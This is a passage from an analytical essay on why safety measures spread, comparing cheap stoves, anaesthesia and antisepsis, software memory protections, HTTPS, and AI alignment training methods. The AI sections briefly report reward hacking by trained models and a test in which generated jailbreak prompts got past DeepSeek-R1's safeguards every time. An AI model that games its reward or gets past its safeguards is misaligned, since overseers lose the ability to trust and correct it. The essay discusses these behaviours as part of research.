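The Nairobi stove easily meets the factories' typical standard. It cost $40 and saved $2.28 of charcoal a week, so it paid for itself in about four months. It is also a bundled measure, because it cuts a household's greenhouse gas emissions by about 3.5 tons a year. More than 98% of the people in the trial had already heard of it. But when Berkouwer and Dean asked them the most they would pay, those who weren't offered a loan named an average of $12. They probably answered honestly, because the researchers then revealed a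 random price, and people could buy the stove at that price only if they had named at least that much.

Some participants received text messages every three days for a month asking what they had spent on charcoal, and then calculated what the stove would save them in a year and what they could buy with the money. They were willing to pay no more for the stove than the other participants, so people hadn't simply overlooked the savings.

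Berkouwer and Dean offered a random subset of participants a three-month loan at about 1.2% interest a month. The loan roughly doubled the average amount they would pay for the stove, to $25, which was about what the stove would save them over those three months. Few people would pay the full price even with credit, perhaps because the loan came due before the stove had paid for itself.

| Price of stove | Would buy without loan | Would buy with loan |
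|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| $30 | 6.9% | 34.2% |

A shortage of cash explains only part of credit's effect. Reminding people of their future loan payments reduced the effect by about $4, so roughly a third of it came from people giving too little thought to a later cost. Borrowers repaid only 72% of what they owed on average, so some may have named a high price because they didn't intend to repay. But credit also more than doubled what people actually paid, from an average of $3.56 to $7.51, counting those who didn't buy as paying nothing. The loan therefore seems to have relieved a real shortage of cash, though by less than the headline figure.

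For these households, a carbon tax would make the stove more valuable without helping them pay for it. Berkouwer and Dean estimate that a $30 subsidy would raise the share willing to buy it from 0.6% to 54.5%. A small AI company might similarly know that a safeguard would save it money but have no engineers free to install it. Increasing next year's savings wouldn't give the company more engineers now.

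### When a private gain speeds adoption

A private gain is most likely to speed adoption if it is real, visible to the person who decides, quick to arrive, and shared with the people who have to change their work. The first three conditions fit easily into the threshold model. Instead of the promised performance gain b, the user weighs

b × r × s × q

where r is the fraction of the gain that is real, s is the fraction of the real gain that the decision-maker sees and believes, and q is how much a dollar of it is worth to the firm now, given the wait.

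Suppose a safeguard adds 5% to a system's running cost, with a promised saving of 10%. Its private net cost would be −5%, and 96% of the hypothetical users in the earlier example would adopt it. But if only 60% of the saving is real, managers believe in only three-quarters of that, and they value each dollar of it at 67 cents because they have to wait for it, they will count a saving of only 3%. The net cost is then 2%, and adoption falls to 50%. Someone who looked only at the promised saving might conclude that the half who didn't adopt the safeguard were irrational.

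Because the three fractions are multiplied, a measure can meet each condition fairly well and still lose most of its appeal. A more accurate forecast could also reduce adoption if users had believed the inflated one. The figures are invented, and none of the four studies measured all three fractions for the same measure.

How the gain is shared also matters, because a worker who loses from a change may be able to block it however much the firm would save. In an AI company, a cheaper safeguard might reduce the computing bill but delay the engineers who install it on a product release. Their managers would probably ask those same engineers whether the safeguard was worth installing. Moving the release date might change the engineers' answer, even though doubling the saving on computing wouldn't.

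## Earlier cases in surgery and software security

Nineteenth-century surgeons largely chose their own methods and did the extra work that a safer method required. They adopted anaesthesia, which makes a patient unconscious during an operation, much sooner than antisepsis, which kills germs in and around the wound. In "Slow Ideas", a 2013 essay in The New Yorker, the surgeon Atul Gawande argued that both were good for patients but only anaesthesia made life easier for surgeons.

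### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

Surgeons in Boston first used ether publicly in an operation on 16 October 1846, as Donnelley (1998) recounts in *Power and mysticism in the introduction of anesthesia in nineteenth century America*. Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, published his first reports on antisepsis with carbolic acid in 1867. The dates of spread below come from Gawande, as summarised in Markovitz Consulting's *How to make lean ideas spread more quickly*.

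| | Anaesthesia | Antisepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Around the world in eight months, and to virtually every American and British hospital in seven years | More than twenty years |
| Patient's gain | No pain during the operation | Less risk of a fatal infection in the following days and weeks |
| Effect on the surgeon | A still, quiet patient and more time to work | Extra steps, and acid that burned the hands |

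Medical journals of the time mostly support Gawande's account of anaesthesia. By May 1847, the editor of the London Medical Gazette described a "burst of enthusiasm" that had reached all of Britain, in *On the Employment of Ether in Surgical Operations*. Two years later, a reviewer of *Etherization in Surgery, with Surgical Remarks* considered it settled that no surgeon could justify withholding anaesthetics in a severe operation unless they would endanger the patient.

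But hospitals that had adopted anaesthesia did not always give it to every patient. According to NYU's *A Calculus of Suffering*, a summary of a book by the historian Martin Pernick, surgeons thought that women, white people and the rich felt more pain than men, black people and the poor, and they operated on some patients without anaesthesia. Penn Medicine reports that surgeons at Pennsylvania Hospital were slow to accept it and at first used it only on women. Anaesthesia therefore took longer to reach all hospital patients than the seven years Gawande gives for its spread to hospitals.

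Anaesthesia also benefited surgeons professionally. American doctors in the 1840s competed for business with homeopaths and other healers, whose treatments often seemed less painful. Donnelley argues that anaesthesia eventually brought the profession authority and prestige, although its reputation took decades to recover.

Antisepsis is a less simple case, because surgeons had reasons to doubt that Lister's method worked. In 1870 he reported that 16 of his 35 amputation patients had died before he introduced it and only 6 of 40 afterwards. Tröhler (2014), in *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system*, points out that Lister gave no figures for 1865, saying the records were imperfect. That year, only 9% of arm amputation patients across the whole infirmary died. The rate had varied between 12% and 50% over the previous four years as epidemics came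 and went, so a fall in deaths after a bad year was weak evidence that his method worked.

Other surgeons reported good results from simpler methods. Lawson Tait, who relied on cleanliness, lost three patients in a hundred operations to remove ovarian growths. He also tried progressively weaker solutions of carbolic acid and reported that patients recovered best with plain water. The Lancet repeatedly suggested testing antisepsis on a separate ward, but nobody seems to have done so. A surgeon who rejected carbolic acid might therefore have believed that washing protected his patients just as well with less trouble. In *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, Worboys (2013) says that Lister's critics had "very good reasons", given what surgeons knew at the time.

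Antisepsis was also much harder to try. Legal Evolution's *Fast versus slow innovations* (2017) notes that it required clean hands, sterilised instruments, fresh sponges and a change of gown after each procedure. A surgeon could see within minutes whether ether had worked, but a single mistake in antisepsis could cause an infection that appeared days later. Lister kept changing his method, and the first reference book on it appeared only in 1880. Even in 1895, a review in *The Book World of Medicine and Science* reported that junior staff in English hospitals changed too often to learn germ-free technique properly.

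Acceptance of germ theory seems to have mattered too. German surgeons took up antisepsis enthusiastically. In England in 1875, according to *Early Medical Teaching in Bristol*, few surgeons followed Lister's method thoroughly or accepted the theory behind it, and French surgeons were lukewarm. Carbolic acid burned surgeons' hands in Germany as well as in England, so discomfort can't easily explain why German surgeons adopted antisepsis first. Tröhler suggests that they found it easier to accept ideas from the laboratory. He also mentions that some continental doctors had used carbolic acid before Lister, but that explanation doesn't fit France, where one of those doctors worked and surgeons were still lukewarm.

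Inconvenience did affect which parts of the method surgeons kept. In 1882 the Chicago surgeon Edmund Andrews reported in *The Present State of Opinion on Antiseptic Surgery in the United States* that most American surgeons approved of the main principles but not of all Lister's procedures. Andrews had found the carbolic putty, oil and tinfoil inconvenient and replaced them with his own methods. He used the acid spray only when opening a body cavity. By this account, most American surgeons took about fifteen years to accept antisepsis in principle and never accepted Lister's full method.

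Gawande is probably right that anaesthesia spread faster than antisepsis partly because surgeons gained from it. But anaesthesia was also easier to try, its effect was obvious, and nobody had to accept a new theory of disease to use it. Because the two innovations differed in so many ways, we can't tell from comparing them how much each difference mattered.

### How much slowdown will software makers accept?

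Software security is a closer comparison, because engineers report the running time a protection adds as a percentage, as AI developers do for classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Many of the most serious software flaws are memory errors. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of the space reserved for some data, or use memory after releasing it. An attacker who triggers such an error can sometimes take over the program.

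Researchers have invented dozens of protections that add checks to existing programs. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues reviewed them and concluded that those with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to be widely adopted. They added that some people in the industry put the limit at 5%, and cited the rules of a Microsoft security contest. They based their conclusion on a comparison of the protections' overheads with which ones were in use. Part of that comparison appears here.

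| Protection | What it does | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | Stops the processor running data as code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | Check a secret value for signs of an overflow | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of the addresses a program returns to | 5% | 12% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | Checks jumps against a list of permitted targets | 16% | 45% | No |
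| SoftBound with CETS | Checks every use of memory | 116% | 300% | No |

The comparison doesn't establish a limit of 10%. Every protection in use had an average overhead of about zero, and the lowest overhead among the unused ones was 5%, so the limit could be anywhere between those two figures. Most of the unused protections also failed to work with some existing software, which could have kept them out even if they had no overhead. The protections' developers measured the overheads themselves, using different machines and programs.

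Address randomisation provides better evidence because Linux used one version of it and not another. It places code at unpredictable locations in memory, so attackers can't easily find the instructions they need. Most Linux distributions applied it to shared libraries, where it caused almost no slowdown, but not to most main programs, because on 32-bit machines it slowed them by 10% on average and up to 26%. The distributions were choosing whether to extend a protection they already used, so the slowdown is a more convincing explanation here.

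Later events fit that explanation. On 64-bit processors the slowdown is much smaller, and Ubuntu, a popular Linux distribution, turned on randomisation for main programs by default in 2016. Szekeres and his co-authors had also set aside protections that needed new hardware, which they considered unrealistic, but Intel began building shadow stacks into its processors in 2020. In September 2025 Apple introduced iPhones whose chips label pieces of memory and block any access with the wrong label, and it left this protection on permanently for the core of the operating system. Hardware makers had to spend heavily on design before any of these protections could run with little slowdown, so the slowdown alone does not measure their total cost.

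The protections in use are still incomplete. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert describe a continuing cycle in which attackers find ways around each new defence (*SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*). Companies that choose protections mainly for low overhead can end up with several that an attacker can get past.

### Rust in Android

Programmers can instead use a language that prevents most memory errors, such as Rust, which gives them about as much control over the machine as C and C++ do. Google introduced Rust into its Android operating system, and in November 2025 one of its security engineers reported the results in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

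| | C and C++ | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | About 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | Baseline | About a quarter as many |
| Time in code review | Baseline | About 25% less |
| Revisions per change of similar size | Baseline | About 20% fewer |

C++, which makes up most of the older code, is the baseline for review time and rollbacks. A rollback means developers have to withdraw a change they added, usually because it broke something.

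The figure of 0.2 comes from a single flaw, which Google fixed before release, in about five million lines of Rust. The difference from C and C++ is so large that having only one flaw to count hardly matters. If Google had overlooked nine more, the rate would be two per million lines, still only a five-hundredth of the rate for C and C++. However, attackers have had less time to search the Rust code, so some flaws may not have been found yet.

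The productivity figures are harder to interpret. Google compared changes of similar size by its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, but it didn't assign the language at random. If teams tended to use Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to older, more tangled ones, Rust would look faster than it is. Rust's advantage in review time also grew between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's increasing experience with the language. A company that had just switched could well see a smaller gain, or a loss while its programmers learned.

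Rust's design gives good reason to expect some gain. Each piece of data has one owner at a time, and other parts of the program can only borrow it under strict rules. When the owner is finished with the data, the program frees the memory. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects any program that might use the data afterwards. A C++ compiler will usually accept the same mistake, so either a reviewer has to spot it or users discover it when the program crashes.

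Finding a mistake early saves work for several people. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and would roll back 40 of them if it used C++ but only 10 if it used Rust. If each rollback takes three working days, Rust saves 90 days of work a year, plus any time saved in review. Rust also does most of its checks before the program runs, so it avoids most of the overhead that ruled out full memory safety for existing C programs.

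Rust is therefore a bundled safety measure, but the performance gain doesn't explain why Google began using it. Vander Stoep writes that Google adopted Rust for security and that its effect on the speed of development was "the biggest surprise". The gain may explain some of the later growth in Rust's use. After subtracting deleted lines, Android's developers added very little Rust before 2023, about as much Rust as C++ in 2024, and slightly more Rust than C++ in the first nine months of 2025. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the appeal of faster work and how much came from better tools, growing experience or Google's security policy.

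Most old code has stayed in C and C++. Szekeres and his co-authors called rewriting it unrealistic because there were billions of lines and some programs needed low-level control of the machine. Rust now provides that control, but the existing code already works, so the benefits of replacing it would have to cover the full cost of rewriting, as with the chlorine plants' old cells.

The productivity gain barely changes that calculation. Faster reviews and fewer rollbacks save money only when developers change the code, so a company saves almost nothing by rewriting a component it rarely changes. Rewriting can also introduce new mistakes into code that users have tested for years. Google has therefore concentrated on new and actively developed code, though it has replaced some particularly exposed older parts, such as those that read images and fonts from websites in its Chromium browser.

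This approach has still reduced the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors, from more than 70% in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Google also kept its older protections, which are still useful because Rust lets programmers bypass some checks in specially marked sections. These sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. When Google investigated its one near miss, it found that an existing protection in Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

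### Protections against processor flaws

Companies can also remove a protection after adopting it. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in the way processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next. A wrong guess leaves traces in the processor's memory cache, which an attacker can sometimes use to work out passwords or other secrets. Software makers restricted the guessing, which made some programs slower.

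Later that year, Linux developers turned on a further protection for all programs on affected Intel processors. It stopped one program from influencing the processor's guesses about another program on the same core, but some workloads lost up to half their speed. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, objected to imposing that slowdown on everyone. The developers soon limited the protection to programs that requested it or ran in certain restricted environments.

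In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, agreed with Intel to switch off Spectre protections in the software that runs general calculations on Intel's graphics chips. They expected a performance gain of up to 20% on some tasks. Their security teams had concluded that protections elsewhere in the system made these unnecessary. But the expected gain gave them a reason to re-examine the protections, and a protection that didn't slow anything down might have stayed in place indefinitely. Linux also added settings in 2025 that let administrators turn off processor protections by type of attack, for example when a machine's users all trust each other.

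Other processor protections have lasted despite large slowdowns. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich found that the fixes for a related flaw called Retbleed added 14% overhead on AMD processors and 39% on Intel ones. Linux enabled those fixes by default on affected machines, although the overhead exceeded the supposed 10% limit. One likely reason is that the researchers had demonstrated a working attack, which made the danger hard to dismiss. A small group of developers also chose the default for millions of users, most of whom never change such settings, so wide adoption is very little evidence of how much slowdown those users would accept.

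### Encrypted websites and HTTP/2

Browser makers deliberately tied a performance gain to security. HTTP is the set of rules browsers use to request pages from websites. HTTPS is the encrypted form, which prevents others on the network from reading or altering the traffic. Under the older version of HTTP, requests on the same connection generally had to wait for one another. HTTP/2, which became a standard in May 2015, lets a browser send many requests at once over one connection, so pages made of many small files can load faster.

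The standard allows HTTP/2 without encryption, but Google and Mozilla chose to support it in Chrome and Firefox only on encrypted connections. They wanted more of the web to use encryption, and they wanted to avoid problems with some network equipment that mishandles unfamiliar traffic it can read. A website owner who wanted the extra speed therefore had to encrypt the site.

Encryption then spread quickly. Firefox's measurements put the share of page loads using HTTPS at about 40% at the end of 2015, 67% two years later and 77% at the end of 2018. But several other things changed over the same period:

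- In August 2014 Google began giving encrypted sites a small advantage in its search results.
- In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, opened to the public. It issued free certificates, the digital documents a site needs for HTTPS, and automated the work of installing and renewing them. Many owners had previously paid for certificates and installed them by hand.
- In January 2017 Chrome began marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages.

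The totals can't show how much HTTP/2 contributed, because its effect overlaps with all of these. The number of sites using it gives a rough upper limit. According to the survey company W3Techs, about 47% of the ten million most popular websites supported HTTP/2 by late 2021, while a clearly larger share used encryption. The encrypted sites that didn't support HTTP/2 can't have adopted encryption for the speed HTTP/2 offered. Even when a site had both, its owner may not have chosen either, since hosting companies often switched them on together.

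Free certificates probably mattered more for small sites. The owner of a personal blog might never notice a slightly faster page, but would notice a yearly bill and an hour of work. Browser warnings gave businesses a different reason to encrypt, because customters might leave a shop marked as insecure. HTTP/2 probably helped most at large sites with many images and scripts, where engineers measured loading times and had long worried that encryption would increase them. A better test would check whether sites that stood to gain more speed encrypted sooner, much as Griliches compared farms with different yields.

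## AI training methods that promised both safety and capability

Browser makers chose to tie faster web pages to encryption. In AI training, safety and performance can be more closely linked, because the same ratings and rewards may improve both. Researchers have claimed this for training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI model, and rewarding each step of a model's reasoning. Developers now widely use human and AI ratings. Rewards for each step have spread less, although OpenAI reported that they improved both safety and performance.

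### Learning from human ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text, mostly from the internet. This pretraining doesn't teach it to do what a user asks, so developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 as part of its research on aligning AI with human intentions, and hoped the method would later help align systems more capable than people.

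*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes three steps, which relied on about 40 contractors:

- Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
- Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
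- The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers with higher scores.

The reward model converts the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The last step also penalises the model for moving far from the version that imitated the contractors. Without this penalty, the model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

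OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. That figure leaves out the researchers' time and the contractors' pay, which Leike included in his higher estimate of the development cost.

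The method did lower performance on some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as a safety tax. The researchers removed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training. They worried about adoption even then, writing, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

### Which part of RLHF developers adopted

RLHF spread quickly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), published nine months after the InstructGPT paper, described it as widely used, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported using it for their chatbots. Nobody publishes a count of the developers who use it now, but some form of preference training seems close to universal among makers of general-purpose chatbots.

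Most of what they adopted made models more useful. While training InstructGPT, OpenAI put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful, and gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The model did become more truthful. On tasks where it should have used only the text in front of it, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But its effect on toxic language depended on what the user wanted:

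| Request in the prompt | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be respectful | About 25% fewer toxic answers |
| No request | About equally toxic |
| Be toxic | Much more toxic |

InstructGPT had mainly become better at following instructions, which protects users who want polite answers but doesn't protect other people when a user asks for abusive ones.

Developers can use the same method to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but they need different ratings. Anthropic collected ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained some models on the helpfulness ratings alone and others on both. Bai and colleagues report that the two aims conflicted. A model that always tries to help will also help with harmful requests, while one trained to be harmless tends to become evasive. A developer could therefore make a model more useful without training it to refuse harmful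 requests.

Most large developers have trained their models for safety as well as helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, describes separate reward models for the two. The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek must have had some reason for the safety training besides the gain in usefulness, and China's rules on what chatbots may write are a likely one. R1's safeguards were not very robust. Huang and colleagues cite a test in which automatically generated prompts got past them every time.

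AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, has used RLHF as an example of a negative alignment tax, meaning a safety method that also improves performance. Critics say RLHF hides failures instead of removing them. The spread of RLHF is good evidence that developers will quickly adopt a training method that makes their product more useful, but much weaker evidence that the gain in usefulness also led them to train models to refuse some requests.

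### AI feedback in place of paid labels

RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human ratings. If a developer changes its definition of "harmful", it may have to collect many of them again. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, people instead write a short list of principles, called a "constitution" (about ten in Anthropic's first version), and a model applies them.

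In the first of two training stages, researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. If asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model may well explain how. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer using one of the principles and rewrite it. After several rounds with different principles, they train a model to give the rewritten answers straight away.

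In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human ratings of harmlessness. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and on human ratings of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to find out whether AI could help people supervise systems that they could no longer check unaided. It also wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of dodging the question, and a way to change the training goal without collecting new human ratings. Companies that used the method could therefore spend less on labelling and offer a less evasive product.

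In tests on models with 52 billion parameters, Constitutional AI produced less harmful models than human feedback did at the same level of helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favours Constitutional AI because Anthropic told its raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Reducing evasiveness was one of the method's aims, but the older models had learned to be evasive because Anthropic's earlier raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues warned that automating the judgments could make them harder for people to see.

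DeepSeek later used AI feedback for a different purpose. For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, its V3 model voted on the quality of its own answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls this "the constitutional AI approach" and credits it with much better results in subjective evaluations. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better.

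In Constitutional AI, Anthropic used human ratings for helpfulness and AI ratings only for harmlessness, whereas DeepSeek used AI ratings to make its models more helpful. DeepSeek mainly adopted the method's cheap source of ratings, which developers can use for almost any goal.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lists Constitutional AI among the methods now common at leading laboratories, but cites only Anthropic's original paper for it, so the claim is closer to an informed impression than a count. AI ratings have probably spread further than written safety principles.

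### Process supervision in mathematics

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning. Outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, rewards that faulty reasoning too. Process supervision instead rewards each correct step. OpenAI's researchers hoped this would make models safer by training them to reason in ways that people had approved and could follow.

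In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways to train a reward model. They used a version of GPT-4 to write many solutions to each problem. One reward model learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, and another learned to judge each step. For the second, contractors labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers then had each reward model pick the best solution to every problem and counted how many of those solutions had the right answer.

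To score a whole solution, they multiplied the chances that its steps were correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with five steps, each rated 95% certain, scores 0.77. If four steps are rated 99% certain and the fifth only 40%, the score is 0.38, so a single doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score.

The process reward model picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly more than the outcome model did. On 234 questions from recent school exams and math competitions, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

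The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of supervision, with the large process model replacing the human labellers. Process supervision again outperformed automatic answer checking, partly because it caught solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. It also outperformed supervision in which the large model judged whole solutions and could catch these too.

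OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that the method had a negative alignment tax, meaning it was both safer and better performing, at least in mathematics. It said this "could increase the adoption of process supervision", but that it was unknown how far the result would extend to other subjects.

The experiment supports a narrower claim because it measured the gain in mathematics but not the gain in safety. The safety claim rested on the argument that reasoning approved by people is safer. The experiment also used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. It compared the approaches by their results and left out the cost of the labels. People had to judge 800,000 steps, while a computer could check the final answers at almost no cost.

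The evidence for the performance gain was also mixed. An earlier study by Uesato and others found that the two approaches did about equally well on primary-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used a more capable model, harder problems and far more human feedback, which may explain why their results differed.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answers

In 2025 DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, with inexpensive rewards based mainly on results. A program checked the model's answers to mathematics problems and ran its code against tests. A minor rule also rewarded the model for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself.

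For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. DeepSeek compared the reward r for each answer with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in right answers more likely and the steps in wrong answers less likely, whether or not the steps themselves are good.

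R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using a learned reward model to judge either steps or answers on reasoning tasks. Models learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to correct this takes a lot of computation and complicates the whole process.

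DeepSeek had some evidence of reward hacking from its helpfulness reward model. In one run, the reward kept rising while the trained model's results in programming contests got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. A reward model that judged mathematical steps might have held up better.

DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. OpenAI had presented human-approved reasoning as the safety benefit of process supervision, but if DeepSeek was right, such reasoning could also make models less capable.

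The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI had shown that a process reward model was better at choosing between finished solutions, while DeepSeek objected to using one in large-scale reinforcement learning, a use that the OpenAI study had deliberately left out. But by 2025 developers expected the largest gains to come from reinforcement learning. How much a developer gained from process supervision depended on the best alternative, and a much better and cheaper one had appeared.

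*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models were crucial to building reasoning models before R1, and that automatic checks became the prevailing approach after it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models.

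These accounts rely mostly on open research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full set of rewards they use to train their best models, so any of them might reward individual steps as well as answers. It is therefore unclear whether developers in general abandoned process supervision or only those who publish their methods did.

Researchers are still working on training methods that give models feedback on each step of a solution. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% contained at least one correct step. On average, the first 34% of a solution was correct. Training on final answers alone discourages these correct steps along with the errors, and the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails.

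Because the exact scores from a process reward model are often noisy, one method uses the model only to find the first mistake. It gives a partial reward to the steps before the mistake and penalises what follows. The method consistently beat training on answers alone for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger, and nobody has shown publicly that the advantage holds for them.

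The cost of labels also remains a problem. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a limited number of step labels with cheap checks of final answers. In reinforcement learning, its reward model did 2.1% better on average than an earlier process reward model. Both papers present process supervision mainly as a way to improve performance. If developers return to it for that reason, they could adopt the version that scores best even if it doesn't make a model's reasoning easier for people to follow.

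### A reward that DeepSeek kept despite its cost

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the intended language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek tested a reward equal to the share of words in the user's language, so a response with 900 of 1,000 words in that language would earn 0.9. The test used a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly.

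DeepSeek kept the language reward, despite a small loss of measured performance, because people prefer reasoning they can read. Yet it rejected process supervision, which OpenAI had said improved performance. These choices make more sense when each method's benefits to DeepSeek are weighed against its expense and difficulty. The language reward needs only a word count, and R1's users could see the benefit because DeepSeek showed them the reasoning. Process supervision needed expensive labels or a second model that the model in training might exploit, and users might never have noticed the difference.

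Readable reasoning may also help people spot a model that is planning something harmful. DeepSeek didn't give this as a reason for rewarding readability, so any safety benefit would be a side effect of a choice made for its customers. This is a single case, and the loss in performance was slight. DeepSeek might well have dropped the reward if it had lowered the model's score on a coding test by ten points.

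### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning training can undo earlier safety training. Huang and colleagues examined three models that different teams made by teaching the same chatbot to reason. Each cell below gives the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, followed by the share of harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

| Stage | s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | LIMO |
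|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 40.4 / 16.7% | 40.4 / 16.7% | 40.4 / 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 58.6 / 60.4% | 55.6 / 50.7% | 49.5 / 29.5% |
| Then SafeChain | 51.5 / 30.8% | 54.6 / 42.1% | 41.4 / 30.5% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4 / 0.8% | 40.4 / 6.3% | 34.9 / 1.2% |

Training on short refusals erased all the gains the models had made on this test from learning to reason. The training took only about ten minutes on eight processors, so the method required almost no development effort but greatly reduced performance. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's score by eight points without making it any safer. However, the safety test is crude; for example, one of the prompts it counts as harmful only asks for a Spanish swear word.

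Training on SafeChain lowered the distilled DeepSeek model's score by only one point. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they probably resembled the distilled model's own style, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* found that this resemblance reduces the loss in performance.

Newer methods do much better. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues compared several of them on a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The safety averages here are recalculated from the eight individual scores because some of the published averages don't match them.

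| Method | Average capability | Safety tax | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 73.35 | – | 60.8 |
| SAVeR² | 73.84 | −0.49 | 94.3 |
| TARS | 72.58 | 0.77 | 84.4 |
| GRPO, single safety reward | 72.49 | 0.86 | 82.1 |
| PPO, single safety reward | 72.21 | 1.14 | 75.9 |
| STAR-1 | 68.70 | 4.65 | 87.1 |
| Alpha-Align | 64.36 | 8.99 | 75.1 |

GRPO and PPO are general reinforcement learning methods, and the others are designed for safety. Methods with a higher tax were not reliably safer. Alpha-Align had the highest tax and the lowest safety score of any method in the table. The researchers may have tuned SAVeR², their own method, more carefully than the others, but several of the others also had a tax of about one point.

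SAVeR² trains on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step it works out one change to the model that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that opposes the reasoning change:

new g_s = g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] g_r

Suppose reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The method drops the −0.6 and moves the model by (0, 0.8), which improves safety without directly harming reasoning. This protection is approximate because each step has a finite size and small errors can add up.

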